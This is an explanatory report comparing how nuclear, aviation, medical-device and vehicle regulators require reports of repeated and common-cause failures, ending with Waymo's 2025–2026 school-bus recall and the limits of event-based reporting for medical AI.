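The current rule on written reports, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system*, refers repeatedly to the same four safety functions: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing residual heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. The NRC's staff guidance, *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022), explains how to apply the rule's criteria, with dozens of worked cases. Its third revision dates from January 2013.

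The criterion for unanalysed conditions now covers any condition that "significantly degrades plant safety". One example is the discovery that a system required to meet the single-failure criterion does not meet it. Another is a missing fire barrier, if one fire could then disable every train that can shut the reactor down. The operator need not report the missing barrier if one train is still protected. The criterion does not apply to small variations or to problems with single pieces of equipment.

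A companion criterion covers serious damage to the main barriers against a release, which are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's coolant circuit and the containment. Cladding failures are reportable if they exceed expected values, which is one of the few places where the guidance compares failures with a prediction. At one plant, radioactivity in the coolant had suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed, but inspectors found holes in about 300, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris, apparently left from repairs during the previous refuelling, had rubbed through the cladding.

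Under the next criterion, operators must report anything that could have prevented a system from performing one of the four safety functions, whether or not the plant needed the system at the time. "Could have" means there was a reasonable expectation of failure. Operators do not have to assume a further random fault, and they need not report the failure of one component if redundant equipment in the same system was working.

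This test applies to each system separately. Boiling-water reactors have a high-pressure injection system with only one train, and operators argued in 1999 that its failure should not count when other systems could cool the core. The NRC disagreed because it wanted to know about the failure of any safety system, whatever else was available. It also removed the word "alone" from the criterion, so an operator must report the loss of both trains in a two-train system even if they failed for unrelated reasons.

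Two further criteria directly address shared causes. One applies when a single cause has made independent trains inoperable, meaning that they could not be relied on to perform their function. They may be two trains of one system, or trains of different systems that the safety analysis assumes to be independent, such as train A of one and train B of another. The original proposal called this "nonconservative interdependence", a phrase that several commenters could not understand. The NRC replaced the phrase with a plainer description in 1983 and explained that such events could reveal common-cause failures nobody had recognised.

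The trains must have been inoperable at the same time, even if the operator discovered the failures on different days. In one case in the NRC's guidance, an emergency water pump fell below its required flow because barnacles and other marine growth had fouled it. Three days later, another pump failed its test for the same reason. The plant had to report the two failures as one event.

The criterion that replaced "outside the design basis" covers two gaps this leaves. It applies to trains in different systems even if the safety analysis does not assume they are independent, and even if one of them was still working when the operator found the problem. In one example the NRC used to explain the criterion, a valve stem was cracked three-quarters of the way through. Some years earlier, workers had installed stems of the same unsuitable material in that valve and in a similar one in a different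 system. Neither stem had broken. The operator would have to report the condition if engineers judged that both valves could reasonably have been expected to fail before routine maintenance revealed the damage.

The rule excludes two kinds of event from this criterion:

- A shared dependency that is a natural or expected consequence of the approved design. If one electrical supply feeds train A of auxiliary feedwater and train A of an emergency injection system, its failure will stop both, as the designers knew it would.
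- Normal and expected wear or degradation. Two pumps in different systems may both have worn bearings, but the operator need not report this if the wear is within the normal range.

Both exclusions remove what the design analysis already allowed for, so the criterion nearly defines an unanticipated failure with a shared cause. Applying them requires knowing what the analysis expected. An operator who has come to regard fast wear as normal may therefore exclude the kind of failure the rule is meant to catch.

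### The wrong lubricant in two pumps

The NRC has used improper lubrication as a standard example since 1983, and a variation on it shows how the criteria differ in what they cover. Suppose a technician puts the wrong grease in two pumps, one in train A of auxiliary feedwater and the other in train A of containment spray, which cools the containment after an accident. The feedwater pump seizes during a routine test. The spray pump still passes its test, but engineers find damage and judge that the pump would have failed before the next inspection. The pumps in the other trains have the right grease and work normally.

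A fifth criterion, which may also apply, requires operators to report any train that was inoperable for longer than the plant's technical specifications allow. These operating limits, which are attached to the plant's licence, set how long a train may be out of service before the reactor must shut down.

| Criterion | Must the plant report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | Probably not | Each system could still do its job |
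| Loss of a safety function | No | Each system had a working pump in another train |
| One cause that disabled independent trains | No | The spray pump still worked, and the analysis does not treat the two A trains as independent |
| One cause that could have disabled trains in different systems | Yes | The same grease would have stopped both pumps, and neither exclusion applies |
| Operation outside the technical specifications | Possibly | The feedwater pump may have been inoperable for longer than allowed |

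The last row depends on when the pump stopped being able to do its job. When a test done on time finds a fault, the NRC's guidance assumes that the fault began at the time of the test unless there is firm evidence, which may include a maintenance record, that it began earlier. In one of the guidance's examples, a standby component was allowed to be out of service for seven days, plus eight hours for the plant to shut down. A review found that workers had assembled the component wrongly 30 days before the test, so the plant had to report it. For the two pumps, however, a report under this criterion alone would cover one seized pump and might give the NRC little information about the other.

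Small changes to the facts would change which criterion applies. If the spray pump had been in train B and had also been unable to run, the criterion for independent trains would have applied. If the grease had gone into every feedwater pump, the feedwater system could have lost its safety function. The guidance describes a similar case, in which a standby pump seizes and workers then find the same wrong lubricant in the redundant pump. The second pump has not failed, because it has not had to run, but it is reasonable to assume that it would have failed if it had.

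The hardest case is a single pump with the wrong grease, because under the guidance, reporting depends on how the mistake happened. If the written procedure specified the wrong grease, workers would eventually have put it in both pumps, and the plant must report the error if it was discovered only when the first pump failed in use. The plant need not report it if the procedure required a test of the first pump before work on the second, and that test clearly exposed the mistake. The physical evidence is the same in both cases, but only in the first could the wrong grease have reached the second pump unnoticed.

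### Several failures as evidence of one cause

Two failures with the same cause might meet one of the shared-cause criteria, but ten unrelated failures of single components would not, provided each component had a working spare in the same system. This is sensible because a large plant always has some broken equipment, but operators have to recognise a shared cause before they can apply the criteria. The guidance therefore describes several situations in which repeated failures are themselves evidence of a shared cause.

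In the clearest case, a control rod stuck during a test at one reactor. Further tests found three more that would not insert and 11 that hesitated before moving. The operator treated each as a single random failure and concluded that none was reportable. Investigators later found that oil had gotten into the compressed-air system, which was supposed to be oil-free, and was making the valves that release the rods fail. In 1985 the NRC used the case to correct what it saw as a general misunderstanding, explaining that although one stuck rod might not cast reasonable doubt on the others, more than one does. According to the NRC's guidance, several failures among the redundant parts of a safety system are enough reason to expect that whatever caused them could have disabled the system, even if the cause is unknown.

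If a reactor has 100 rods, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking when tested, four or more will stick in only about one round of tests in 275,000. An operator who finds four stuck rods therefore has much more reason to suspect a common cause than chance.

The guidance takes a similar approach to safety valves that open at the wrong pressure. One valve outside its limits counts as a fault that began on the day of the test. Several valves with similar errors suggest a drift that built up while the plant was running, so the operator has to evaluate how they failed and may have to report the drift. In another case, a pressure switch tripped at 853 pounds per square inch when the limit was 840. The drift of one switch is not reportable unless it points to a generic or repetitive problem. This plant had reported the same problem before and used the same type of switch in other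 safety systems.

None of these examples gives a fixed number of failures that requires a report. A threshold such as three failures in a year would be easier to enforce, but it would miss two failures that are dangerous together, and it would produce reports about unrelated faults in large groups of components. The NRC's approach fits the engineering better, but an operator who explains each failure separately, as the one with the stuck rods did, will conclude in good faith that there is nothing to report.

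The reporting rule also does not require operators to search for shared causes. Under the guidance, they need not begin design studies to look for ways one system might disable another, but they must report any such interactions they find during routine work. The duty to look further comes from the corrective action programme, so a poor extent-of-cause review can also lead to a missing report.

### Deadlines, old events and doubtful cases

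How quickly a plant must report depends on how soon the NRC might need to act:

- **Within 1 hour:** the declaration of an emergency, or an emergency action that departs from the technical specifications.
- **Within 4 hours:** the start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require, an unplanned automatic or manual trip of a running reactor, a genuine demand for emergency core cooling that injects water or should have done so, and events that will lead to a news release or a report to another government agency.
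- **Within 8 hours:** serious damage to a main barrier, an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety, the loss of a safety function that still exists when the operator discovers it, and several other events, such as the genuine activation of certain safety systems.
- **Within 60 days:** the written report.

The NRC had proposed dropping the four-hour category for simplicity. North Carolina objected that its radiation agency advised state officials during an incident, and that it was difficult to get information from a busy plant unless a rule required prompt reporting. The final rule kept the category, partly for events that worry the public and partly for those that might lead the NRC to activate some of its response plan. The eight-hour category is for events that might call for action within about a day, such as a special inspection.

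Neither of the two shared-cause criteria requires a telephone call, so if the two greased pumps met no other criterion, the NRC might not hear about them for two months. Before 2001 the limit for written reports was 30 days. The NRC raised it to 60 so that operators could finish finding the cause and send fewer corrected reports, and it said that repairs should not take longer as a result. For a repeated failure, a report with the right cause is more useful to other plants, but they have to wait longer for it.

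The 60 days generally start when someone first notices the problem. If a technician notices it and an engineer reviews it a week later, that week counts. Plants may need to evaluate a previously unrecognised condition to determine whether it is reportable, and under the guidance, they should do this faster for more serious issues.

The written report must give the cause of each failure, if known, and the maker and model of each failed component. It must also list corrective actions and refer to any previous similar events at the same plant that the operator knows of. The operator does not have to look for the same failure at other plants, so comparing plants is largely left to the NRC.

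Operators must report events discovered within three years of occurring. Most of the industry's letters asked for two years, about one refuelling cycle, but the NRC kept three because it tracks plant performance over that period. The limit rarely exempts a flaw built in at construction, because the flaw still exists when someone finds it. It matters more for temporary faults. If records show that a system was briefly unable to work four years ago, the plant does not have to report it, although the event might have been the first of a series. If the fault returns, the new report should mention the earlier event.

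Many decisions about whether to report rely on engineering judgement, and since 1983 the NRC's policy has been that an operator in doubt should report. A plant can retract a telephone report by calling again, and the NRC keeps both the report and the retraction in its database. The NRC deletes cancelled written reports from the separate database for those reports, so a possible clue is lost if the reason for cancelling later proves wrong. Operators may voluntarily report an event that meets no reporting criterion but might interest other plants. Telling the NRC's inspector at the site does not count as a report.

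### Defective parts and foreign reactors

Part 21 of the same regulations requires suppliers as well as operators to report defects in safety-related parts and services that could create a substantial safety hazard, because the company that made a part may know more about it than the plant does. A company that discovers a departure from a part's specification must evaluate it within 60 days or send the NRC an interim report. If the departure turns out to be such a defect, a director or responsible officer must notify the NRC within two days of learning this and send a written report within 30 days. A supplier often cannot judge the hazard because it does not know how each customer uses the part. It must then tell its customers about the departure so that they can evaluate it. An operator that has properly reported a defect under Sections 50.72 or 50.73 does not have to report it again under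 Part 21.

This duty can reveal a defect before it causes repeated failures, because it covers delivered parts whether or not they have failed. But it depends on the supplier recognising that a part departs from its specification. A part that meets a poor specification may go unreported, and so may one that the factory later improves without deciding that the old version was defective.

Countries share event reports mainly through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs it jointly with the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which also runs the exchange of common-cause failure data. Participation in the reporting system is voluntary, and the full reports are available only to people in the field. An engineer can learn from them that a puzzling failure has happened abroad, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because national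 authorities choose which events to submit based on whether they think the events hold lessons for others.

### The 2026 proposals

The NRC's proposals had not changed the written-report rule by 16 July 2026, two weeks after the agency announced its overhaul of reactor licensing. The Code of Federal Regulations lists no amendment to the rule since August 2007, and the criteria adopted in 2000 were still in force. Proposed rules do not change anyone's duties until the commission adopts a final rule. The final rule could still change both reporting sections, because they are in the part of the regulations under revision.

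Part 21 is a separate part of the regulations, but the plan to end NRC oversight of suppliers would affect how well it works. The NRC would have fewer ways to discover a defect that a supplier had missed or not reported, and would rely more on the supplier's own report.

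## What makers and operators of aircraft, medical devices and vehicles must report

A nuclear operator's duty to report depends mainly on whether a safety function failed or could have failed. Aircraft, medical devices and cars are far more numerous than nuclear plants, and the companies that design them rarely operate them, so lawmakers divide the duty between makers and users. Their rules commonly use four triggers for reporting: harm to a person, a malfunction that could cause harm, a defect in design or manufacture, and a rising trend. Only the trend trigger requires counting failures, though repetition also affects the others in less obvious ways.

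### Deaths and injuries

In the United States, hospitals and nursing homes must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the maker within ten working days of learning that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. They report serious injuries to the maker, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. The maker then has 30 calendar days to report either kind of event to the FDA. These duties, set out in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply even if no one has proved that the device contributed to the harm.

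Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, gives makers less time to report worse events. They have 15 days to tell national authorities about a serious incident, ten if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents can include near misses, meaning events that might have led to death or serious harm. A maker that is unsure whether an incident must be reported has to report it within the deadline anyway. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "serious incident", but with its own list of harms.

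The authorities may agree to periodic summaries instead of individual reports if similar incidents keep happening with the same device and the maker has found the cause, taken corrective action or documented the problem well. This saves work on a known problem, but a second cause that produces the same symptoms would be harder to notice in a summary.

### Malfunctions that could cause harm

US device makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction, happening again in that device or a similar one the maker sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Suppose an infusion pump stops without sounding an alarm while delivering saline to a healthy patient. The patient is unharmed, but the same fault could kill someone who depends on the pump for a heart drug. The maker must report the first such failure within 30 days.

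Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, so the maker must report further cases. The presumption lasts until two years have passed without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or until the maker has valid data showing that the chance of one is remote. Since 2018 the FDA has also let makers of many devices combine similar malfunctions into quarterly summaries, but they must still report a new type of malfunction individually. That exception helps with unanticipated failures only if the maker recognises the type as new. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that cause no serious harm, so the maker may hear of one only through a complaint or a repair.

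The FAA's *§ 121.703 Service difficulty reports* lists 17 kinds of failure that US airlines must report, including false fire warnings in flight, engine shutdowns from several causes, and emergency exits found to be defective, even during training. An airline must also report anything else that, in its opinion, has endangered an aircraft or may do so. Each report covers a 24-hour period and is due within the next 96 hours. The airline may not withhold a report even if some of the facts are missing.

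One item on the list requires airlines to report cracks and corrosion that exceed the maximum acceptable to the manufacturer or the FAA. A mistake in the design analysis can make this limit too high. If the manufacturer wrongly believes that small cracks are harmless, as Boeing did before the Aloha accident, a fleet could have thousands of cracks below the limit without any airline having to report one under that item.

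FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024), an internal order, traces the general clause and the list to an earlier regulator, which first asked operators to report anything that endangered an aircraft or could have. Operators complained that this was too ambiguous, so the regulator added a list and kept the general wording. A 1949 manual had also required a monthly report of chronic conditions that were hazardous because they kept happening.

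The FAA treats its present monthly summary as the successor to that report, but the wording has changed. Airlines now list flights that mechanical trouble interrupted or diverted and that they did not have to report individually, along with the number of engines they removed early. They do not have to say which problems are chronic, so someone at the FAA has to find the repetition. The FAA cancelled its main instructions for handling these reports in 2011 without immediately replacing them. By the time the new order took effect in March 2024, the agency described its management of the data as very inconsistent.

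European law is broader. The *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), a consolidated text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers people or an aircraft, or could do so if not corrected. Regulation 376/2014 makes captains, designers, mechanics, air traffic controllers and ground handlers individually responsible for reporting listed occurrences that may pose a significant risk. They have 72 hours to report, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority or EASA.

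The European list of technical occurrences includes the loss of redundancy of a system, whereas the US list for aircraft makers includes the complete loss of more than one hydraulic or electrical generating system. The European item can therefore require a report while a backup is still working, when a shared weakness can be found with the least harm.

Organisations in the EU must analyse "groups of occurrences" as well as single ones. If the analysis identifies a safety risk, they must send the authority any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the original notification, and final results, in principle, within three months. The regulation does not specify how many similar events make a group. One item on the maintenance list explicitly mentions repetition, covering recurrent problems with the quality of flight-recorder data.

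The 72-hour reporting period may also start some time after the failure occurs. According to EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, the period starts for a design or production organisation when it identifies the unsafe condition. For data that an aircraft records automatically, it starts when the responsible analyst detects the event, so slow analysis can delay the report without breaching the deadline.

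The European Commission amended the list in July 2026, with changes for drones, information security and aviation security (EASA, 2026). A new item covers abnormal system behaviour caused by an information security incident. Its examples include malware and corrupted data (quoted in Papageorgiou, 2026, *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*).

### Confidential reports

Mandatory reporting depends on people admitting to events that may embarrass them. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

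The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Each report has a strip with the sender's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions, then return the strip and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They can also send an alert to whoever can fix the hazard.

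The FAA has bound itself not to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which NASA does not keep confidential. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it will not penalize a person who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and that the person has had no other violation in the past five years. It may still record that a violation took place.

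European protection works differently because the employer usually knows who reported. Under Regulation 376/2014, employers may not penalise staff for what they reported, and national authorities generally must not prosecute an unintended breach that they know about only from the report. Neither protection applies to wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can override the protection from prosecution.

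These schemes can reveal failures that are not on any mandatory list, since people can report anything they think was unsafe. They are a poor measure of how often a failure happens, because nobody knows what share of pilots report.

### Defects

*Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which contains the FAA's rules for aircraft makers, lists 13 kinds of dangerous occurrence, such as engine failures and fires caused by faulty equipment. The maker must report any failure that has led to one of these. Once a product has left the maker's quality system, the maker must also report any defect that could lead to one, even if nothing has failed yet. The deadline for both reports is 24 hours after the maker determines that the event or defect meets the test.

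A maker does not have to report a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use. This exemption is sensible for a mechanic's isolated mistake, but it would have been risky in a case like Salem's, where the supplier blamed maintenance although the breakers also had a rough surface left by the factory. The exemption does not cover defects that could cause a listed occurrence, so a maker that looked closely enough to find such a surface would still have to report it.

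A road vehicle maker's main duty to report begins when it determines that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. Under Part 573 of Title 49, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. The report must include an estimate of the proportion of the vehicles that have the defect and a chronology of the events that led to the determination, including warranty claims and field reports. The maker must then notify owners and offer a free remedy.

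NHTSA holds that a company's duty to report also arises when the company should have decided that it has a defect, even if it never formally did. This discourages companies from deliberately delaying the decision to avoid the deadline, but NHTSA usually applies the rule afterwards, once investigators have obtained the company's emails.

Repetition helps to determine whether a defect exists. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a US appeals court held that a vehicle component is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, not counting those expected from age and wear. The court took "significant" to mean more than a trivial number, not necessarily a majority, and the threshold depended partly on how serious the failures were. This gives regulators flexibility, but a maker with a handful of ambiguous crashes can argue in good faith that it has not reached the threshold.

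### A fixed limit on engine failures

The FAA does set a numerical limit for one kind of aircraft failure, engine shutdowns in flight. Twin-engine airliners need special approval to fly routes far from a suitable airport because they may have to fly for hours on one engine. Makers of these aircraft and their engines must normally report the world fleet's shutdown rate each month, averaged over the past 12 months.

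The limit is 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for aircraft approved to fly up to three hours from an airport, and 0.01 for those approved to fly farther. At the higher rate, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 17,000. At the lower rate, the chance during a five-hour diversion is 1 in 20,000. The stricter limit compensates for the extra time in which the remaining engine could fail.

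Both figures are based on the assumption that the engines fail independently, and a fleet average cannot show whether they do. The rule therefore also requires makers to investigate any shutdown attributable to their design and report what they find, even when the fleet is well within the limit. If the shutdown rate approaches the limit, makers must give operators instructions that will keep the rate down.

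### Trend reporting under Article 88

The engine rule works because a shutdown is easy to recognise and airlines record every flight hour. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation tries to do something similar for thousands of very different devices. It makes a rising trend reportable even if none of the individual events would be. A maker applies it in several steps:

1. It selects the events to follow. They are incidents that are not serious, together with side effects that it already expects.
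2. It sets a baseline, the foreseeable frequency or severity of these events for the device or its category over a specified period. The baseline has to appear in the technical documentation and product information.
3. It chooses an observation period and a statistical method, and writes both into its post-market surveillance plan before looking for an increase.
4. It counts the events, compares them with the baseline, and tests whether any increase is statistically significant.
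5. It judges whether the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk, and whether it has led or may lead to risks that outweigh the benefits.
6. If so, it reports the trend. The authorities can make their own assessment and require the maker to act.

Because of the fifth step, a significant test result is not enough to require a report. For example, a harmless annoyance may not be reportable even if its frequency doubles. The Article prescribes no test, confidence level or observation period, and sets no deadline in days for the report.

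The threshold for a significant increase depends heavily on the maker's choices, as an invented example shows. A company expects 20 false alarms per 100,000 treatments with its infusion pump, and hospitals carry out 100,000 treatments a quarter. It chooses to treat a quarterly count as significant if the chance of a count that high or higher, at the expected rate, is less than 1 per cent. The Poisson formula then gives a threshold of 32 false alarms in a quarter.

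If the true rate rises by half, to 30 a quarter, the count will reach 32 in only about 38 per cent of quarters, so the company could easily miss the increase for six months. Testing a full year's data in the same way would detect a rise of that size about 95 per cent of the time, but patients might have used the worse pumps for a year by then. A sequential test would reduce the delay.

The baseline matters as much as the period. If the company had cautiously predicted 30 false alarms a quarter, its threshold would be 44, and the same increase would look like normal performance. Makers therefore have a reason to predict a high number, although doing so makes their product look worse in the documentation. For a new device, the baseline has to come from trials or from similar products, and GS Yuasa's estimate for the 787 battery shows how misleading a similar product can be.

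Despite these weaknesses, Article 88 fills a gap left by the other duties. A maker that examined each false alarm separately could correctly decide every time that nothing serious had happened. Article 88 requires the maker to consider them together and to state in advance what would count as too many.

### Early-warning data and the GM ignition switch

US law also requires vehicle makers to report data that can reveal trends, but leaves more of the work of finding them to the regulator, NHTSA. In 2000, investigators linked a series of fatal crashes to Firestone tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers. Ford had already replaced tyres in other countries but had not been required to tell NHTSA. Congress responded with the TREAD Act, which requires makers to report foreign safety recalls within five working days.

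The Act also led to the early-warning rules in Part 579 of Title 49. Every quarter, larger vehicle makers send NHTSA details of claims and notices in which someone blames a vehicle for a death or injury. They also send counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports, sorted by model and by part of the vehicle, along with production figures that give a rough measure of exposure. The data are due 60 days after the quarter ends. No number of complaints automatically triggers a defect report.

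General Motors was sending this data for most of the history of its faulty ignition switch. In 2002 an engineer approved a switch that took much less force to turn than GM's specification required, and GM put it in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, cut power assistance for the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags.

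Drivers soon complained of stalling. GM's engineers classed this as a matter of customer convenience because a driver could still steer and brake, though with more effort. In 2005 the company advised dealers to suggest that drivers remove heavy items from their key rings. Other GM staff were looking into crashes in which airbags had not inflated. Few of them knew that the key's position controlled the airbags, so the company treated the stalls and the airbag failures as separate problems, although they had the same cause.

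NHTSA also had some evidence of the same pattern. In 2007, the head of the division that screened complaints proposed investigating airbags that failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions. A review panel found no clear trend in the data, and the agency reached a similar conclusion in 2010. By then, a Wisconsin state trooper had linked the key's position to the airbags in his report on a fatal 2006 crash, and GM and NHTSA had copies.

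GM also made the pattern harder to find in 2006, when the engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures were concentrated in older cars, but they could not see from the records that the switch had changed. An engineer working for a bereaved family's lawyer took switches apart in 2013 and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014 and later extended it to about 2.6 million vehicles. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM admitted failing to report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and paid a $35 million penalty.

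The early-warning system had a statistical problem as well as a human one, because a shared cause that adds a few airbag complaints and a few stalls will not stand out in either count. The airbag count includes many crashes in which the airbags should not have inflated, and the stall count includes stalls from every kind of engine trouble. Better tests on the separate counts would probably have helped less than one person who knew how the switch worked and read the crash reports.

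### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Treatment of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft makers, 14 CFR 21.3 | A failure that caused a listed occurrence, or a defect that could | 24 hours after the maker determines this | None needed |
| US airlines, 14 CFR 121.703 | A listed failure, or another that the airline thinks may endanger an aircraft | 96 hours after the 24-hour period it covers | None needed; a monthly summary covers lesser interruptions |
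| US makers of long-range twin-engine airliners and their engines, 14 CFR 21.4 | Engine shutdowns in flight | Monthly, or quarterly with FAA approval | Fixed limits on the fleet's shutdown rate |
| EU aviation staff and organisations, Regulation 376/2014 | A listed occurrence that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 for the organisation | Organisations must analyse groups of occurrences |
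| US device makers, 21 CFR Part 803 | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed | Assumes recurrence; allows summaries of some known malfunctions |
| EU device makers, Article 87 | An event that led or might have led to death or serious harm | 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on severity | Allows summaries of similar, well-understood incidents |
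| EU device makers, Article 88 | A significant increase in lesser incidents or expected side effects that threatens the balance of benefit and risk | No number of days | Repetition above the baseline is the trigger |
| US vehicle makers, 49 CFR Part 573 | A safety-related defect | Five working days after the maker determines this | Helps to show that a defect exists |
| US vehicle makers, 49 CFR Part 579 | None; routine data | 60 days after each quarter | NHTSA looks for trends |

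## Repeated failures in deployed AI systems

General Motors had to bring millions of cars into workshops to replace a faulty ignition switch. A driverless taxi company can correct the software in its whole fleet within days, but a bad update can spread just as quickly.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out. Waymo declared the defect and explained its cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

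The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. The feature had not caused this before. Waymo had in effect assumed that the feature would still be safe when the predictions it relied on changed.

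The earliest event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past it. Waymo's own field monitoring detected the event. In October, the company's engineers found the fault while analysing an increase in such events. A safety committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next scheduled release, and every affected car had the correction by 17 November. The fleet-wide fix was complete eight weeks after the first known event, much faster than the decade or so that GM took to deal with its faulty ignition switch.

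NHTSA learned of the problem separately, from a media report. On the same day in September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this event as of 17 October, when the agency opened its investigation. But the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar events had occurred.

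The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to document 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing them. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo about these violations. The letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asked whether the company had stopped running cars at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it had a software fix and planned a recall. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass buses, Waymo decided on a recall. It reported 3,067 affected vehicles, 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service at school times because it believed the fix was sufficient.

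### What happened after the fix

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

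The January event looked like the earlier ones but had a different immediate cause. In September the software had moved a car on to avoid blocking a bus, whereas in January it relied on a person who gave the wrong answer. If failures count as repeated only when they share an underlying cause, the January event may not be a repeat of the defect Waymo had recalled. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a month earlier, had defined the incidents by what the car did. It covered any case in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had its stop arm out, or that was about to load or unload, was doing so, or was just finishing. This definition includes the January event regardless of the company's diagnosis. A similar definition might have connected the power-line failures before Byron, which plants had filed under several causes.

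By late January the Austin district had counted 23 violations, and its spokesperson said that they had continued after the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The Atlanta count begins three months before the software release that Waymo blamed, so any violations in those three months must have had another cause.

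NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

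The fix may have helped even though most of the events came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, but roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the new inquiry. If the cars passed two buses a week before the fix, or 18 in all, and 19 in the 35 weeks after it, most of the events would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three-quarters. The Austin figures also suggest an improvement, with 19 violations reported by late November and only four more by late January, though the Christmas holidays account for part of the slowdown.

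Waymo's statement about citations is also weaker than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket, as happened in the first known event, on 22 September. The remedy probably reduced the problem but did not end it, and investigators have not established why. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, Austin recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But human drivers meet far more buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of encounters for both. Even if Waymo is right, its remedy may not have worked, because a fleet can be safer than human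 drivers and still have a fault that its operator believes it has removed.

A similar sequence followed with roadworks. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because they might enter closed construction zones. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country and issued another recall, this time over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Two recalls for similar behaviour do not prove a single cause. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on the remedy, whereas in the school-bus case it had kept the service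 running because it believed that the fix it had already installed was enough.

### Medical errors that show up only in rates

Many errors by medical AI are much harder to see than a car passing a school bus, because even a system that works exactly as approved will make some mistakes. US reporting duties for medical devices mostly start from an event, such as a death, an injury or a malfunction. A doctor who discovers that an AI system missed a tumour can report the error, but cannot tell from one case whether the system has become worse.

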